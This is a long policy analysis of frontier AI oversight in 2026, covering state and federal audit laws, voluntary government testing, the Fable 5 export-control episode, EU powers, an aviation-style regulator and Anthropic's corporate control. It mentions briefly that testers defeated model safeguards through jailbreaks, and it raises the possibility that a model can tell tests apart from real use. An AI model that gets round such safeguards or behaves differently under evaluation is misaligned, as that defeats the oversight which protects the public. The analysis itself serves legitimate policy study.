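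A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state. A thorough auditor would probably look into this anyway, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

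The act requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, although Brundage and colleagues found that no generally accepted and detailed criteria existed for frontier AI. Nobody has to approve the auditor in advance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act sets no waiting period for staff who move between the two companies, and it does not clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

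The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a document about defeating safeguards, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, but the act gives them no express right to the full report. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

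A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A company just large enough to be covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first penalty would be less than a day's revenue. In the earlier example, Tarn gained $30 million by cutting its tests short. Even if it were certain to be caught, the penalty would not deter it unless the bad publicity cost it far more than the fine.

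### Whether compliance means safety

Suppose that Tarn is subject to the Illinois law and a tester gets past its safeguards after nine hours. If Tarn promised in its framework that the safeguards would withstand 40 hours of expert attack, the auditor will report a deviation. If Tarn promised only "robust" safeguards, the auditor will probably find that Tarn substantially complied, although the model is just as dangerous. Tarn could also replace the 40-hour promise with the vaguer one, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

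A compliance audit therefore does not test safety, but it can establish basic facts needed to judge safety, such as whether Tarn tested the version it sold. Regular audits would also put some pressure on developers to write clearer frameworks, since an auditor could say publicly that it could not tell what a promise required.

Financial auditors also check compliance more than they judge whether a company's decisions are wise, and they can approve the accounts of a badly run business. But companies do not write the accounting standards their auditors apply.

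An auditor could assess a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work that two international standards bodies published in 2023. To meet it, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. A certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic received one in January 2025 from Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord.

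A certificate is evidence that a company has a system for noticing problems and making someone responsible for them. At Tarn, the certifier would look for a record of the nine-hour bypass, an assessment of the risk and a decision by someone with the authority to make it. A note that the chief executive had accepted the risk might be enough. The certificate does not prove that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give an attacker, and the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

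Management standards may still improve behaviour. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their toxic emissions more than other plants did. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed no such benefit in the 1990s, when its members assessed themselves. Outside certification may explain the difference, but managers who sought it may also have cared more about pollution to begin with.

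### Licensed private verifiers

To find out whether Tarn's safeguards are good enough, someone has to judge the framework as well as Tarn's compliance with it. A public agency could do this, but it might lack the expertise and change its rules too slowly. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government license private regulators to do it instead.

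Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would lead private regulators to invent better methods than a government agency would.

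The results of private regulation are hard to measure when the harms it is meant to prevent are rare. If the goal were fewer crashes by self-driving cars, a government could compare the crash rates of companies under different private regulators every year. It cannot do this with engineered pandemics, because there are too few to compare. The government would have to examine the private regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

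In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

Offering legal protection in exchange for certification can encourage testing, but it can also discourage safeguards that the certifier does not require. Suppose Tarn expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, and certification would halve whatever damages it owes. Tarn would then spend up to $100 million a year to become certified, which could pay for a great deal of testing. But suppose an additional safeguard, which the certifier does not require, costs $30 million a year and would prevent $40 million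 of harm. Without the certificate, Tarn would buy the safeguard. With the certificate, the safeguard would save Tarn only $20 million, so Tarn would not buy it. Legal protection therefore makes sense only if the certifier's requirements are good enough to make up for the safeguards that developers would no longer choose to buy.

### What California enacted

Under the first version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves this version along with later ones. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs).

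Legislators removed that presumption, and the bill the governor signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising auditors as IVOs. It must consider their expertise, methods and independence, and write procedures for suspending them. IVOs may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

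The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway, so the law gives developers little new reason to pay for one. An injured person could presumably also use a critical report against the developer. This is better for the public than a legal shield that took effect before anyone knew whether the certifiers did good work.

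The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. Auditors will have to describe their methods, keep their evidence for ten years and state in each report what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

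Earlier drafts of AB 1405, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids people to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. A developer could therefore reward an auditor for a favorable audit with a job as soon as that work ends.

Auditors do not have to pass a test of their skill to register, so registration is not a licence like a doctor's. While the bill was in committee, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. That concern is fair, but the delay until 2029 reduces it, since the agency should have published its criteria for IVOs by then. The public will also be able to report misconduct, and the agency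 can remove an auditor from the register.

Other states are moving more cautiously, with Connecticut choosing a pilot and Virginia a study. A pilot could be more informative if two verifiers independently assessed the same system, because officials could then see how often the verifiers disagreed.

| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | What the auditor judges | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
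| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | Nobody | – | – |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's framework and related duties | Anyone with demonstrated competence |
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | The risks of an AI system | Auditors that the state recognises as IVOs |
| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors, from 2029 |
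| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | Anyone with demonstrated competence |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Very large developers, in addition | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Federally licensed IVOs |

California will regulate auditors but will not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, though the state does not license auditors.

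### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits. It would also license some of the auditors, or verifiers, and limit state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The limit drew opposition from both the right and the left. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption, the power of federal law to displace state laws, a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

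On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of the system. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Counting spending as well as revenue would cover well-funded companies that the Illinois law misses. The official would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to make vague promises.

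Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models used only by the developer's own staff. Such a review comes much closer to testing safety than a compliance audit does.

But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. Few people would find that chance acceptable, especially if they bore the risk while the developer and its customers got most of the benefits. An IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and safety experts have no special skill at that.

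The reporting rules are stronger. An IVO would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for gentler wording before the government saw the findings. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond, and the IVO would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new evidence made an earlier finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to report the change. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

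The bill's verification part sets no fine for a developer that receives a critical assessment, responds on time and leaves the problem unfixed, if the problem is more serious than a routine finding but short of an emergency. The developer would still have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. Fines for other violations, such as denying the IVO access, could reach $1 million a day, and the same limit would apply if a developer broke its own framework. If Tarn broke its framework for six weeks to gain $30 million, it could be fined up to $42 million. The maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection was above about 71%.

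The developer would choose and pay its IVO, so the evidence about client-paid auditors also applies to IVOs. The bill contains some protection against leniency. The official could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the colleges in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems.

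However, a lenient IVO would face little risk of liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill therefore protects even a grossly careless IVO, which seems too generous. Without some protection, a small specialist might refuse work that could bankrupt it, but a limit on damages would have provided protection while keeping some of the deterrent.

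OpenAI backed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Its support is some evidence that the largest developers could accept the requirements. OpenAI would also have gained from one federal system instead of different audits in different states, and the cost of an IVO would be small for a company of its size.

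Nat Purser, who directs US policy at Brundage's auditing institute, had reservations about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases. Purser still wanted changes. Because the institute works on auditing, its support for a bill that requires audits is not surprising.

The dispute over state law continued after July. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the sponsors had narrowed preemption in response to critics. The bill would still have prevented states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill was aimed at. State attorneys general could have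 helped enforce the federal rules, but states could not have added stricter ones.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. If the revision became law, a developer might need both a federal audit and an Illinois one. SB 315 allows Illinois to avoid this duplication by accepting compliance with a federal law instead of its own, if the federal audit and reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would give the government a more direct role in checking models than Trahan's bill would.

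## Government testing and the power to stop a release

Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, but it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. To do that well, a government needs to be able to test the model, demand information about it, and block or reverse its release. These powers are separate, so a government that can only test may find a danger it cannot stop, and one that blocks without testing or information may stop a harmless model. The table shows who held each power in December 2026.

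| | Test a model | Demand information | Block or reverse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | If the developer agrees | Through subpoenas under general laws; some states require incident reports | No general power; export controls, on doubtful legal grounds |
| United Kingdom | If the developer agrees | No power specific to frontier AI | No power specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mainly after release |

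The American government used to demand more. In 2023 an order from the Biden administration invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, brought some testing back on a voluntary basis. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold for hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together,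 so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can strengthen their defences early.

The order covers only hacking, so a model whose one dangerous skill was designing biological viruses would fall outside it. It also gives officials no way to act on a bad test result, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

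OpenAI and Google were submitting models for review by late June, but Meta had not yet signed an agreement (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing what developers had agreed to.

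The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. They do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the government than of developers.

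### Eighteen days in June

The government soon showed that it could stop a model without the new framework. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defence. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped attack those safeguards before the launch. In thousands of hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

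On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it cut off all users.

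The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, says that every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests.

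On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a much broader aim than fixing a bypass when he said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026, Fortune).

The legal basis for the order was weak. The department had often sent such private letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national anywhere. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence.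 But the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the technology itself was not transferred.

Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train an imitation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, while Anthropic itself chose to negotiate.

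Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access.

The episode is a warning about oversight that depends on developers' consent. A developer with an alarming model can decline to take part, as Meta's absence in June showed. The threat of export controls makes refusal riskier, which is why HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. But cooperation didn't protect Anthropic, which had shown the government its model before the launch. Such pressure can get results quickly, including a new filter within weeks, but it leaves developers unsure what will satisfy the government and gives courts and the public little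 to examine.

### What Britain's institute does with its results

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has tested frontier models since 2023. Developers give it early access under voluntary agreements. Its staff test whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking, measure how well it works without supervision, and try to defeat its safeguards. They then tell the developer what they found.

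The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though finding them was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. An agency that has tested many developers' models can therefore judge whether a nine-hour bypass like Tarn's is unusual, which an auditor with one client would struggle to do.

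The developer decides how to respond to the test results. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and does not certify that a model is safe. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American team got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. Neither government could have prevented the release, though it was probably reasonable because the model's dangerous abilities were still modest.

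Tests can still change what a developer does. In 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works best in cases like this, where the fix is easy and the developer wants it. A finding that called for a six-week delay would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

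### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold or of learning that the model will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

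These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

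A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn had sales of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or ten times what it gained by cutting its tests short. A fine that size would deter Tarn if the chance of paying it was above 10%.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The act still binds companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance in some other way.

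Signatories agree to have each model evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. This second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offered poor access or very little time could expect few replies. The developer also chooses the evaluator, which causes problems of its own.

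No European official has to approve a model before people can use it. Under the code, the AI Office receives a report on the model by the day of release, though the developer can sometimes send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. If the Commission acted against a model, it would therefore usually be recalling one already on sale. A model that an American company used only for its own research would probably be outside the act.

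### An aviation agency for AI

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are. A government agency or licensed private bodies would test them for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei thinks that requiring developers to publish information was enough while the dangers were uncertain, but that Anthropic's own models have shown it is no longer enough.

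Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At least one outside evaluator would see each company's unredacted risk report, test its best models and publish a review. The framework also suggests pooling funding and assigning highly rated evaluators at random, which would relieve much of the pressure auditors face when developers choose them.

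An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was not independent or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also lists optional restraints on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

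This last restraint would give the evaluator enormous influence. If an evaluator with good credentials and full access wrongly passed a model, the agency could not step in, even if the agency's own experts disagreed. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, which would probably have prevented the June order. The agency would also rely on documents that developers publish at release or every six months, so it might not see the evidence before the public had the model. In this respect, the framework follows aviation regulation less closely than the essay does. The framework also leaves open whether the agency could stop a developer's own staff from using a dangerous model.

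Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is closer to how aviation is regulated. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The model would stay off the market until officials decided, whereas under Anthropic's framework it would go on sale in the meantime.

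House members Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act and released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably observe models long before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law.

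Neither bill is law. According to Mascellino, even the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September states that it may eventually make sense to write its voluntary controls into law.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Aviation is an attractive model because flying is so safe. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people.

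A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner in the United States until the FAA certifies the design. The agency has long relied on manufacturers' own employees for much of the checking. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees did this work on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

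The crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not been involved enough to understand the system properly. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the agency.

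The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts.

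The FAA failed again after the first crash, in October 2018. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came in March 2019. China grounded the MAX one day after that crash, Europe after two days, and the FAA after three.

The FAA already had the power to test, to demand documents and to ground the plane. It lacked up-to-date knowledge of the design and, after the first crash, the will to act. An AI agency could easily fail in the same way. If Tarn weakened a filter after the evaluators had left, the model on sale would differ from the one the agency approved, just as the final version of MCAS differed from the one the FAA had assessed. A licence should therefore require developers to report such changes and give the agency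 time to retest.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation and doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and strengthened the rules against interfering with them. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good argument against letting AI developers' staff certify models for the government, but a weaker one against delegating to outsiders whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

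The comparison with aviation is also limited in a way that better rules cannot fix. Aviation regulators learn from millions of flights, and investigators can usually work out why a plane crashed. An AI agency would have to prevent some disasters that have never happened, using tests that a model may be able to distinguish from real use.

### The case against a powerful agency

Governments find it hard to hire people who understand frontier models, because developers pay them far more. Britain has partly overcome this problem. Its institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will accept lower pay for public work. An AI agency would also need far fewer people than the FAA, because it would oversee only a few developers. But it would recruit from the same small pool as the outside evaluators, so creating one quickly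 could leave those evaluators short of staff.

Certification can be slow. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in 2012 and received it in 2017, and a frontier model would be long out of date after a five-year wait. This is a serious problem for the MONITOR Act, since any backlog would keep useful models off the market. But government can act faster. The June executive order allows 30 days for testing, and the Commerce Department stopped Fable within three days of its release. An agency could save more time by starting its tests during training. The law could also set a deadline for a decision and allow one extension if the agency explained in writing what it still needed to find out.

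Regulatory capture is a deeper worry. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large developers may support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complicated approval process requires, while start-ups and open-source developers don't.

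Thresholds reduce this danger, because most start-ups neither earn $500 million nor spend $1 billion on research. But a company that grows past the threshold would still face rules that its larger rivals had helped to write. Those rivals should have to publish whatever they send the agency about its rules.

Capture can also make an agency too lenient, as when FAA managers overruled their own experts. This currently seems the more likely danger in AI. Technology leaders reportedly telephoned Trump in May, which led to a narrower order. Self-governance would not solve the problem, because developers would then control the decisions directly. Aviation has a better solution, in which a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and criticises the FAA. A similar body could do the same after serious AI incidents. Foreign regulators also help, as when they grounded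 the MAX before the FAA did.

The last objection is that a president could use the agency to punish some companies and favour others. The Supreme Court made this easier in June when it sided with Trump in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about his dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member whom the law had protected from removal without good reason. Just Security notes that some observers already suspected the government of targeting Anthropic in June, because the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February.

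The decision matters less for an agency modelled on the FAA, whose head the president could already dismiss, than for the safety board, whose independence from the White House has been one of the main checks on the FAA. Congress could still limit what a political appointee may do. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, forbid it to consider anything unrelated to the listed dangers, and give developers a fast appeal to a court. A president can already pressure developers without any of these limits, so a well-written statute could reduce political control.

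Court review would not be enough, because developers may not sue. Anthropic negotiated in June instead, and a developer that will need approval for its next model has even more reason to avoid a lawsuit. The agency should therefore have to publish its decisions, with evidence redacted where necessary, whether or not the developer complains.

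## Who owns and controls the leading developers

A regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the people who control the company decide what it builds and whether it fights the order. At most companies, those people answer to whoever owns the most shares. The leading AI developers have separated control from ownership, sometimes to stop investors from pushing the company into taking risks and sometimes just to keep the founders in charge.

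### Votes, money and purpose

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote on matters such as the choice of directors. In a company with dual-class stock, some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose each founder's share has ten votes and everyone else's has one. If the founders own a fraction e of all the shares, they have a majority of the votes when

10e > 1 − e.

Any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9%, is therefore enough to outvote the owners of the other 91%.

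Big investors have opposed dual-class share structures for years, but they keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in dual-class technology companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it.

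A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This helps protect directors who give up profit for safety. But in Delaware, where most such companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, about a year after adopting it.

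A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for named beneficiaries. If the property includes voting shares, trustees with no stake in the profits can control part of a company.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic uses all of these devices. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share sale, describes the company's structure as novel. The table combines the share classes in that filing with the holdings from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

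| Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders' company (one Class F share) | None | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Class A shareholders, including the public | In proportion to their shares | The other 49.9% |
| Amazon and Google (Class N shares) | 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock | None, except where the law requires a vote |
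| Employees (Class E shares) | None | A few limited matters |

Anthropic's co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic between them, and they could still win every general shareholder vote.

Most of the co-founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share, or its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. If the company that holds the share has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days, the share disappears and ordinary shareholders decide the general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

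The trust's majority on the board is less secure than the table suggests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that one of the trust's four seats is "designated". If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore freely choose only three directors, the founders choose three, and employees could decide who holds the deciding seat.

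Vacancies also affect who controls the board. In October, Anthropic's trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the board was split evenly between three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust could restore its majority by filling the fourth seat.

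The trustees cannot directly forbid a release. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can request outside reviews of risk reports and give advice, but otherwise they act by choosing directors. To stop a dangerous model against the chief executive's wishes, they would need their directors to overrule or dismiss him, and would have to replace any directors who refused. That could easily take longer than the few weeks a release decision allows.

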